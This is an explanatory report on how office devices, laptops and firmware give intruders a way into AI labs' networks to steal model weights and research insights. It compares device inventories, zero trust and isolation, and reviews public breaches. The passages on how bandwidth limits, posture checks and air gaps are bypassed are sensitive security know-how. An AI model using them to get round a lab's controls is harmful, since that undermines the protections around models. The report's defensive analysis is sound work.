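# Printers, firmware, laptops and connected devices as ways into AI labs' networks

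## The devices, the networks behind them and what an intruder wants

Office printers, security cameras, conference screens and laptops are all computers, and most of them share a network with other computers. An intruder who takes control of one can therefore try to reach the rest. Banks, ministries and factories have faced this problem for decades. It now concerns AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because rivals, criminals and foreign governments may want to steal their model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train.

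### Endpoints, peripherals, connected devices and firmware

An endpoint is a device at the edge of a network that people use directly, such as an engineer's laptop. A peripheral, such as a printer, a headset or a meeting-room screen, serves other computers or the whole office. Usage varies, and TechTarget's *endpoint device*, a reference entry for IT staff, counts printers as endpoints. The distinction is useful for security because companies commonly install monitoring software on laptops but can seldom install it on printers.

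Connected devices, also called internet of things (IoT) devices, extend the network beyond ordinary computers. TechTarget gives wearables, appliances and industrial sensors as examples. In an office, a thermostat that reports a meeting room's temperature would count. A printer on the office network is both a peripheral and a connected device.

Firmware is the software built into a device's hardware, which runs before or beneath the operating system. When someone presses the power button on an office laptop, firmware starts the hardware and then loads Windows or macOS. NIST's *firmware*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects several official definitions, most of which describe programs and data that are stored in hardware and cannot be rewritten while they run. Manufacturers can still update firmware, and an intruder who manages to replace it may keep access even after the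 operating system is reinstalled. Firmware is partly why hardware attestation exists, which is a signed report, rooted in a chip, of what a device is and what software it started.

### How an office laptop connects to the weights

Labs arrange their systems differently, but they generally have a corporate network, a research network and weight storage. The corporate network handles mail and documents and connects laptops and office devices. Staff write, train and test models on the research network. Weight storage is the set of servers that hold the models' weights, either inside the research network or behind further barriers of its own.

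A lab cannot lock a model's weights away completely, because the model is useful only when it runs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on large trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service that customers' programs call, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting requires a path to the weights and people or programs with permission to use it.

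An intruder's path into a lab often starts at a researcher's laptop. The researcher uses it both to read mail on the corporate network and to sign in to research systems, so it tends to accumulate credentials, the digital proofs of identity that give access to other systems. These include passwords, browser cookies that keep someone signed in to a website, access tokens that do much the same for programs, and cryptographic keys that let a machine prove its identity without a password. Someone who copies a cookie or token while it is still valid may be able to act as the researcher without knowing the password.

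Programmers also expose credentials by accident. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) repeat the earlier study's figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, contained an unprotected secret. They add that AI development environments are full of such keys and tokens.

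A single API key can be worth a great deal. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes the theft and use of a key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A later campaign against METR failed to reach internal data. The case is not evidence that thieves usually find such keys on laptops.

### Foothold and lateral movement

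An intruder's foothold is the first device or account they control inside an organisation. Moving from there to other machines or accounts is called lateral movement.

A hotel theft can illustrate both a foothold and lateral movement. Suppose a thief wants a necklace that a guest has left in the manager's safe. A guard watches the lobby, so the thief comes in through the laundry, where nobody checks the people carrying sheets. The laundry is the foothold. It contains nothing worth stealing, but a key hanging by the door opens the linen cupboards, and in one of them a housekeeper has left a pass key to the offices. The thief uses it to enter the manager's office, where the combination of the safe is written in a desk diary. Moving from the laundry to the cupboard to the office is lateral movement.

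An intruder might enter a lab's network through a printer or a contractor's laptop, then move through it using genuine credentials. Anyone reviewing the access logs would see what looked like staff doing their jobs. Each entry in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' catalogue of attacks covers one technique, but they note that a real campaign will usually chain several together.

### Three roles a device can play

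Accounts of break-ins often report that a printer or camera "was compromised" and leave it there. The phrase can cover three quite different events.

In the first case, the intruder gets in through the device. The intruder controls the printer before anything else in the building, and better protection of the printer might have kept them out.

An intruder who has already entered by another route, perhaps with a stolen password, can also use a device as a hiding place or stepping stone. The intruder might move to a camera because nobody inspects cameras, or because the camera can reach machines that the first foothold could not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a compromised wireless device as a "beachhead" from which an attacker goes on to others nearby. Securing the camera would not have prevented this kind of intrusion, though it might have shortened it.

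An intruder may also use the device itself to spy on the room. Its microphone, camera or even just its location can give him what he wants, so he may never need to access another machine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list security cameras, printers, smart televisions and meeting-room touch panels among the devices that could be used this way.

A device can change roles during an intrusion. The distinction between the three roles still matters when learning from a breach, because a count of "attacks involving printers" that combines them will overstate how many attacks a safer printer would have stopped.

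*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that a search of the room on 30 September 2026 found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

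*Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege the engineer had altered a recorder in the back of a television so that no data passed between the two devices. If so, the television was only a place to put the recorder, not a way into the network, and network monitoring software would have had nothing to detect. The engineer also worked for the company, so he needed no foothold to get into the building.

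### Weights and insights as targets

Which devices matter depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder who wants model weights has to copy a lot of data. RAND's 2024 study put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at terabytes, based on estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4. Copying one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. Defenders can look for a transfer that large and slow it down. The lab can also keep the weights on a small number of servers, and at the second of RAND's five security levels and above, they are never stored on laptops.

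Stolen weights are immediately useful because the thief avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still has to pay for the computing that runs the model and work out its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which may be possible from the weights themselves.

Some insights are bulky, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. A four-kilobyte page of code would cross a 100-megabit connection in about a third of a millisecond. At the workshop behind the 2026 study, experts said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Insights are spread over source code, documents, messages, devices and people's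 memories, so there is no single place to guard.

Stolen algorithmic ideas are valuable for what the thief can build with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards if they had the chips, data and engineers to train one. A criminal group without those resources would have to sell the idea to someone better equipped, whereas a state with its own AI industry could use it directly.

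The usefulness of an office device to an intruder depends on whether the target is model weights or research insights. A thief after the weights can use a researcher's laptop for the credentials it holds, but must still get into the servers. A thief after insights may need only the laptop, since it can hold the code, notes and chat history. A camera pointed at a whiteboard might also capture a diagram that took a team a year to work out, though it could not be used to copy terabytes of weights. The two targets partly overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

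### RAND's attackers and security levels

A lab has to decide which attackers it means to keep out, because it can't defend equally against an amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study provides a common scale for this decision, sorting operations into five "operational capacity" classes (OC1 to OC5) by people, time, money and existing access, and matching each class to a security level (SL1 to SL5). The budgets are for a single operation, and each class includes the abilities of those below it.

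| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical actors | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
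| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
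| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by those states |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. The experts it consulted also agreed much more about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do than about what the two strongest can.

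Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than a ten-person criminal group, but already has the access that the group would spend months trying to get. RAND puts both in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same. As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The engineer in the OpenAI case, if the charge is true, would belong to OC3 even if he had acted alone and spent very little.

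RAND estimates what each class can do in a single operation, but a persistent attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, twenty attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against one target.

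In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to insights. They kept the five attacker classes and added five security levels for insights alongside the existing levels for weights. A lab may aim for a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The study lists 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights. Three of those six are forms of watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder.

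The attacker classes still date from 2024 and rank attackers by headcount and budget, which may already understate what small groups can do. In September 2026, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that one financially motivated actor had done this with a team of AI agents. Collecting credentials in bulk is far easier than breaking into a well-defended lab, so the case does not show that an OC2 attacker can now do what an OC4 attacker can. But a lab that chooses its security level by the number of people it expects to face should allow for AI agents doing some of the attackers' work.

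## Three views of where to put the defence

Suppose an intruder controls a printer in an AI lab's office and wants to reach the lab's models. The lab could have prevented this by securing the printer and every device like it. It could have set up its systems so that being on the office network gives no access to anything. Or it could have accepted that some device would eventually be compromised and put its strongest defences around the models.

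Security engineers disagree about which of these approaches justifies the most spending and inconvenience to staff, but few would drop any of them completely. Most organisations combine all three.

### Know and secure every device

Engineers who put devices first point out that nobody can defend equipment they don't know about. Offices accumulate devices the security team never chose, such as a door-entry panel that came with the building or a screen one team bought for itself. If only the laptops are monitored, an intruder has good reason to stay on the other equipment. If an intruder is listening through a conference-room microphone, the only remedy is to secure the microphone or remove it.

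In RAND's 2024 study, this approach becomes more demanding as the expected attacker gets stronger. At SL2, the level for opportunistic professional hackers, the security team can see and track every device on the network, so it notices a computer with an unencrypted disk or a device without multifactor authentication. Guests get a separate network. Security updates, including those for firmware, must reach personal devices within seven days and production systems within 21 days. A device that misses its deadline loses access.

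At SL3, the level for criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND adds 802.1X, a standard that requires a device to prove its identity before it joins the network. When someone plugs a printer into a network socket, the switch at first carries only the messages needed for this check. It passes the printer's credentials, often a certificate the IT department installed earlier, to an authentication server. If the server accepts them, the switch opens the connection and can place the printer on a part of the network reserved for printers. Otherwise the printer stays off the work network. Wi-Fi works similarly, with the wireless access point in place of the switch.

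802.1X verifies a device's identity but not the software it is running, so a printer whose firmware an intruder has replaced may still hold a valid certificate and get in. RAND's SL3 therefore also makes network access depend on compliance with security policy, such as having the required monitoring software and an encrypted disk. RAND applies this to all devices, "including printers, keyboards, thermostats". A thermostat can't run the same monitoring software as a laptop, so in practice it needs a separate policy. No device may hold credentials it doesn't need, which limits what an intruder can take from a printer. The lab also buys its equipment, including peripherals, only from suppliers it has reviewed.

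SL4, the level meant to defend against leading state-sponsored groups, requires much more. The source code behind all hardware used on devices must pass an audit, though RAND admits that graphics processors, which do most AI computing, and network cards are "a particularly large gap". The lab bans phones and other unauthorised devices near the network, with varying strictness for employees and guests. Machines with sensitive access run a pared-down operating system like a Chromebook's, which gives intruders fewer ways in and makes unusual behaviour easier to spot.

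The main objection is that this is expensive and can never be complete. Suppose a lab has 5,000 connected devices and brings 99 percent of them up to standard. Fifty remain, and an intruder may need only one. Some of the fifty may be impossible to fix. Microsoft's *Adopting guidance from the US National Cybersecurity Strategy to secure the Internet of Things* (2023) repeats the strategy's warning that many connected devices are difficult or impossible to patch.

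NIST's catalogue of security controls lets organisations limit device authentication to a certain number or type of devices, because it is hard to do on a large scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the highest security level, quotes that passage and specifies device authentication only for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, in the areas that hold weights. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to existing standards, so it is not advising labs to let printers join the network unchecked.

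Defenders of the device-first approach can reply that a lab can remove some insecure devices instead of repairing them. A hospital has to own a scanner even if it runs old software, but an AI lab can do without a smart television. If the lab needs a device that it can't secure, it can put the device on a separate part of the network where it reaches almost nothing. With the inventory, a team can identify the devices that fall short and isolate them.

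This reply works well for office equipment but much less well for researchers' own computers, which have the most valuable access and are among the hardest to lock down. A lab can't remove them, and their owners constantly install new software on them. At SL4, RAND would allow only trusted applications to run on devices with access, and it expects that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software.

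### Trust no network location

Companies have traditionally put a firewall around the office network and given machines inside it broad access to internal services. Ward and Beyer, who worked at Google, pointed out in *BeyondCorp* (2014) that an attacker who gets through the firewall can then reach the whole internal network relatively easily. They also thought that mobile devices and cloud services were making the boundary harder to enforce. Google decided to remove the privileged internal network and move its corporate applications onto the internet, where each application would check its own users.

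Google says this project, called BeyondCorp, began in 2009. *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*, an e-book by Duo, which sells access controls, reports that Google named the Aurora attacks as an example of what prompted the project. The attackers stole trade secrets from several leading American companies, including Google.

This approach is generally called zero trust. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes it as protecting resources rather than network segments. The user and the device must each pass authentication and authorisation before a session with a resource begins, and being in the office does little to help them pass. Authentication establishes the identity of the user or device, and authorisation determines whether they may have the access requested.

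Suppose a Google engineer opens an internal bug tracker from a café. Her request goes to an access proxy in front of the application. A certificate identifies her laptop, and she signs in to identify herself. Google uses the information in its device inventory to decide how far to trust the laptop. An access control engine then checks the user and the device against the application's requirements, and allows or refuses the request. She would go through the same process at her desk in the office.

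King (2019) describes Google's version as a system of tiered access, in which a more sensitive application can require a more trusted device. A laptop that has missed an update might still open the canteen menu but lose access to source code until its owner installs the update. For this to work, the company needs accurate information about its machines. Google keeps its device policies in central systems, where staff can set rules for the whole fleet or for one machine and audit the exceptions (Google, 2019).

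Supporters also argue that the approach makes work easier, which matters because staff work around security that gets in their way. In *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive*, Saltonstall (2017) reports that new Google employees had an easier start because they no longer needed a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into the office network, and that staff could activate a loaned laptop quickly. Saltonstall worked for Google's cloud business, which sells a product built on the same ideas, so this account is partly advertising.

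Microsoft extends zero trust to printers, sensors and other connected devices. Each device gets its own identity. When a device requests access, the system verifies that identity, checks whether the request is typical of the device, and grants only the access the device needs. The system would refuse a printer that suddenly requested source code, even if the printer was on the same network as the code server. Microsoft also recommends dividing the network into small segments to hinder lateral movement. Google gives segmentation a smaller role and says that, for BeyondCorp, it rejected segmentation as the main way to protect sensitive resources.

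This design appeals to an AI lab because it makes the fifty neglected devices from the earlier example matter much less. An intruder on one of them has a network connection but no right to use anything. However, the lab has to build this protection into every important application, and any old service that still grants access based on being on the office network leaves a hole. A lab also can't buy the whole design as one product. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later practice guide with example designs.

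Critics point out that a laptop can pass every check while an intruder controls it. Many zero-trust systems rely on a posture check, which tests a device's settings and software before it gets access. The check may confirm that the disk is encrypted, the operating system is current and the security software is running. A laptop can meet all these conditions even if a researcher has just run a malicious program on it. Once she signs in, the program may be able to send requests from her machine under her name, and the access control engine treats them as coming from an authorised researcher on an approved device.

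The usual reply is that zero trust limits what the intruder gains. He can reach only what this researcher may reach, he has to keep passing checks, and the system can cut him off if he does something unusual. How much this helps depends on the employee whose access he is using. Someone in the finance department may have no access to research systems, but an engineer who works on training runs may need to read most of the code that a thief would want, so a theft could look a lot like her normal work.

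The access system also becomes a target, because an intruder who controls its decision engine, or the inventory it relies on, can get his own requests approved. RAND treats attacks on access control systems as a separate category from credential theft.

Zero trust also doesn't stop a device from spying on the room it is in. It checks requests for access to resources such as source code, and a meeting-room microphone can record conversations without making such a request.

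### Assume devices will be lost and isolate the models

Engineers who favour isolation think that a strong enough attacker will eventually control some device in the building, probably an employee's laptop. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend any organisation's internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If that is right, further work on securing laptops will help less and less, and the lab should make sure that a captured laptop is not enough to steal a model. It can do so by limiting how fast data leaves, requiring a second person's consent, and cutting the most sensitive systems off from outside networks.

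#### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A bandwidth limit slows the theft of a model's weights because the files are large. Copying one terabyte through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second takes about 9.3 days, which gives the security team more than a week to notice. The limit does little to stop the theft of small files, such as a one-megabyte research note, which takes 0.8 seconds to copy.

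RAND proposes much tighter limits than this. At SL4, the total data leaving the place where the weights are stored should not exceed a set share of the weights' size each year. RAND suggests 5 percent but says the figure needs more research. The lab should enforce the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. For a one-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is 50 gigabytes, or an average of about 12.7 kilobits a second. At that rate, copying out the full model would take twenty years, but the research note would still take less than eleven minutes.

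Twenty years is too optimistic, because a thief may not need a full copy. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full model. If the lab in this example based its limit on the full terabyte, a thief could take a useful 100-gigabyte version in two years.

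The number of people with access also matters. In RAND's example for SL3, a researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, and no more than about 50 accounts have this allowance. One account would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. An intruder who controlled all 50 would need 20 months, or two months for the 100-gigabyte version, so individual quotas are safe only if there is also an overall limit. For SL3, RAND proposes an overall limit of about 1 percent of the weights' size a year.

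RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to it.

At least one lab has tried limiting the data that leaves the systems holding its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits, which the company calls a "more unique, experimental control". The limits alone did not yet make theft very difficult, but Anthropic expected that they would over time. Setting them had already improved the company's ability to detect intrusions, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why.

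#### Two-party approval

Under two-party approval, no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who has taken over one researcher's laptop and account would still need someone else to approve a request for the weights.

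RAND applies the same idea to changes in the code that guards the weights. At SL3, at least two people must approve each change, and nobody may have a way to bypass this rule, even in an emergency. An intruder who controls two laptops could still propose a change from one and approve it from the other, so RAND adds a delay at SL4 between proposal and approval, for example 24 hours. The intruder then can't push a change through overnight while the laptops' owners are asleep, and other staff have time to notice it and object.

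The protection is weaker if the two approvals are not independent. An intruder who takes over the system that manages all the company's laptops may gain control of both approvers' laptops at once, and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people can't easily collude.

#### An air-gapped network with weight enclaves

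The most complete plan for isolation comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes engineers from AI labs and government security specialists. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard in March 2026.

One proposal is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The lab would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models there. The network could span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

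The air-gapped network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so a researcher can't open a session and type commands. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere in the network, where the rules on code are looser. An intruder on an office laptop would have to cross into the air-gapped network, then into an enclave, and then get the data out through both barriers.

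In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues remove peripherals. They put all equipment on the air-gapped network in specially built rooms and ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from those rooms. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

A serious drawback of the plan is that a lab could not serve customers from the network, because the public can't reach anything on it. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, where a model's main value comes from internal use. They don't know whether a lab could still train one model across several sites if large transfers had to go by courier. The bandwidth limit also depends on their stated assumption that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If that stops being true, the lab needs some other control.

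#### Objections to isolation

The most serious objection to isolation is that it protects weights far better than insights, as the calculation with the one-megabyte note shows. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and which many more people need to know.

Thiergart and colleagues would reduce this problem by also putting AI research and software inside the air-gapped network. An intruder on an ordinary office laptop would then find much less. But researchers would still talk to each other outside those rooms, and they would have to do most of their work without phones, wireless headsets or video calls. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and moving research into the air-gapped network is plainly such a measure.

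Air gaps also fail in practice. Many Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test whether anything inside can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malware built over 15 years to cross air gaps using USB devices, all probably the work of states.

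The figure of 300 comes from one person, and RAND does not say how many networks it covers. The defenders found these unintended connections through testing, and a connection does not mean that anything was stolen. Still, organisations with decades of experience and strict rules evidently can't keep their networks completely separate, and an AI lab new to the practice would be unlikely to do better.

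Supporters of isolation answer that a brief failure need not be a disaster if the bandwidth limit holds. At 10 megabits a second, an hour's connection lets out 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. That is still enough for 4,500 one-megabyte notes. The limit also helps only if the accidental connection passes through the limited hardware, and a phone plugged into a machine inside the enclave would bypass it.

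### How the approaches combine

RAND's security levels draw on all three approaches. For zero trust, RAND refers to a four-stage scale of progress from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Each level in the table includes the measures in the rows above it.

| Level | Devices | CISA's zero-trust stage | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Modern hardware for devices with sensitive access | Traditional | Encrypted, mostly in cloud data centres |
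| SL2 | Every network device visible and trackable | Initial | Only on servers |
| SL3 | 802.1X; policy checks on all devices | Advanced | Reached only through restricted interfaces; several people approve each full copy |
| SL4 | Audited hardware; unauthorised devices banned | Optimal | Physically separate, with output limited in hardware |
| SL5 | Hardware made in-house or from a few highly trusted suppliers | No further stage | On a completely isolated network, or inside purpose-built secure hardware |

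Companies also mix the approaches. Duo's diagram of BeyondCorp, Google's zero-trust system, includes both 802.1X and a device inventory, so the system depends on the kind of record that device-first engineers want. Anthropic uses bandwidth limits and two-party approval alongside controls on employees' devices, and it has said it may eventually need to put its model weights on air-gapped networks.

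The approaches compete for money, staff and researchers' patience. A lab with a hundred security engineers has to decide how to divide them between tracking down unknown devices, rebuilding internal applications and isolating the weights. A lab that worries mainly about criminals taking its weights could reasonably put isolation first. For a lab more worried about a rival state learning its methods, laptops and meeting rooms deserve a larger share of the resources.

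### The facts on which the choice depends

Much of the disagreement depends on where intrusions start. If many begin at printers and cameras, finding and fixing the last fifty devices is worthwhile. If intruders mostly get in through developers' computers, working on those fifty is a distraction, and the main problem is that zero trust is weak against an approved laptop that has been compromised. Intrusions through firmware would be a bigger problem for anyone who relies on posture checks, because a check that runs in the operating system may not detect a compromise beneath it.

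Public breach reports can only partly answer this. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless or noisy intruders compared with the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

It also matters what a lab's devices can reach. A printer is a much better foothold for an attacker if it shares a network with an administrator's computer than if it can exchange data only with a print server. For laptops, the amount of research code and the number of credentials on each person's machine matter most. If a typical researcher can read nearly everything, losing one laptop means losing most of the research insights, however well the weights are protected. Outsiders seldom know these details, and a lab may not know them itself without checking.

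Hardware attestation lets a lab check a device's signed report of the software it started. If intruders replace firmware, the report may differ from what the lab expects, and the lab can refuse the device. If they steal a browser cookie, or persuade a developer to run a malicious program on an uncompromised laptop, the report may be accurate and still match. Whether a lab should spend heavily on attestation therefore depends on how many real intrusions would alter the report.

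## Intrusions through printers, cameras and other office devices

Public reports describe few serious intrusions that started at a printer, camera or similar office device. In the clearest case, a Russian state group entered corporate networks in 2019 through a phone, a printer and a video decoder. In most other well-known cases, the intruder got in some other way, and an office device mattered only later or not at all. Reports may be few because intruders seldom use these devices or because investigators seldom notice when they do.

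### The phone, the printer and the video decoder

In April 2019, Microsoft's security researchers saw a known hacking group's systems communicating with devices at several customers' sites. The devices were a printer, an office phone that carries calls over a data network (VoIP), and a video decoder, which converts video streams for display on a screen. Microsoft reported that August that the group had used them to get into corporate networks. Two still had the manufacturer's default password, and the third lacked its latest security update.

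The intruders recorded local network traffic from each device. They looked for other insecure devices, moved between them and searched for accounts with more privileges. Microsoft caught the intrusions early, so it could not determine the group's ultimate goal. It reported no theft of data. CERT-EU's *Corporate IoT* (2019), a memo from the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, adds that responders changed the credentials of affected service accounts, which are accounts used by programs rather than people. The intruders may therefore have obtained some credentials.

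This is good evidence that a capable state group will use office devices to get into a network. Microsoft investigated the intrusions itself and published technical traces that other defenders could look for in their networks. But it did not name the customers or explain how it ruled out an earlier foothold elsewhere. CERT-EU wrote more cautiously that the group "reportedly attempted" to compromise the devices. Its memo relies on public information, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Microsoft's finding.

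The case is weak evidence of how often hackers get in through office devices. Microsoft calls the group Strontium, and others call it APT28 or Fancy Bear. In the year before the post, Microsoft had sent nearly 1,400 notifications to organisations and people that Strontium had targeted or compromised, but it did not say how many of these involved office devices. The group preferred to send targeted emails with infected documents, according to CERT-EU, so printers and phones were probably a secondary route even for this group.

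Changing two passwords and installing one update would have fixed the weaknesses that Microsoft found. But Microsoft wrote that, in most cases, customers' IT teams do not know such devices are on their network.

### The webcam in the Akira attack

S-RM's *Camera off* (2025) describes an attack in which criminals used a webcam to deploy ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. S-RM, a consultancy that responds to cyberattacks, handled the incident for the victim. It attributed the attack to Akira, a group responsible for 15 percent of the incidents S-RM worked on in 2024.

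*Akira ransomware group bypasses EDR via a webcam*, a summary by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an attack in which intruders used a webcam after breaking into a server. They got into the server through Windows' remote desktop service, which lets people operate a computer from elsewhere. They downloaded their ransomware onto it, but endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a computer for signs of attack, recognised the file and quarantined it. The intruders then searched the internal network and found the webcam, which had no EDR software, so they could run the ransomware there.

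The attack worked because the camera could reach files on other machines. Encrypting only the camera's own files would have done little harm. A network that kept cameras from connecting to file servers would have blocked this route. Securing the camera would have blocked it too, but the intruders were already inside the network and could have kept looking for another unmonitored device.

The evidence for this order of events is fairly strong. Victims know when ransomware has hit them, which gives investigators a reason to trace the attack back to its start. S-RM also had access to the victim's systems. However, the victim is unnamed, and INCIBE repeats S-RM's findings without testing them.

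### The Verkada cameras

Verkada sells security cameras that customers manage through its cloud service. In March 2021 intruders got into an administrator-level account at the company and used it to watch live video from customers' cameras. They saw hospital patients, children in classrooms and prisoners in cells, according to ID Tech Wire.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada gives a much lower figure, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* that it has no evidence he accessed more than a subset of the cameras belonging to 97 customers. Both figures can be right, because the FTC counted the cameras he could have viewed and Verkada counted those it had evidence of him viewing.

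Verkada's figure depends on how complete its records are. The FTC alleged that the company had no centralised logging or alerting, according to *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024), a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale. If so, the hacker might have watched other cameras without leaving evidence that Verkada could find.

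The FTC also alleged that Verkada did not require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customer data adequately or test its networks for weaknesses. An intruder had already installed malware in Verkada's cloud systems in December 2020, and it went undetected for three weeks. Outside security firms recommended better monitoring, but ID Tech Wire reports that Verkada did not put it in place.

Verkada agreed in 2024 to pay $2.95 million and improve its security. The Justice Department said the settlement also resolved claims under the US law on marketing emails, so the sum is a poor measure of how serious the breach was. Because Verkada settled, no trial tested the allegations about its security. The breach itself is well established, since the company does not deny it.

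The intruders would still have seen the video even if a customer had updated every camera, changed every password and put the cameras on a separate network. An AI lab would have to deal with this risk when it chooses a supplier, or keep its recordings on its own premises. It could also keep cameras out of rooms where researchers discuss their work.

### The neighbour's Wi-Fi

APT28, the group in Microsoft's 2019 case, also broke into an organisation in Washington, D.C. through neighbouring organisations. The security company Volexity discovered the intrusion in 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It published its account more than two years later in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024).

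The hackers had found working passwords for the organisation by trying likely ones on many accounts. According to SC Media's *Neighboring Wi-Fi networks exploited in APT28 attack*, they could not use these at first because of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The organisation's Wi-Fi did not require this second proof, but a hacker had to be within radio range to use it. So the group broke into other organisations nearby until it controlled a device close enough to connect.

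SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes hackers who used a neighbour's device to reach the target's internal network. The target's own printers and cameras had no part in the entry. The hackers were apparently looking for information connected with Ukraine.

Volexity investigated the case for a month and a half, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. Its account is therefore first-hand and detailed, although it doesn't name the client. The many news articles about the case all draw on Volexity's work, so they don't independently confirm it.

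A lab's device inventory would not include a computer in the building opposite, but checking every device that joins the network could still have helped. If the Wi-Fi had required a certificate installed on each approved laptop, the hackers would have needed more than a password. According to TechTarget, Volexity advised securing Wi-Fi, adding multifactor authentication and fixing known software flaws.

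### Target and the casino fish tank

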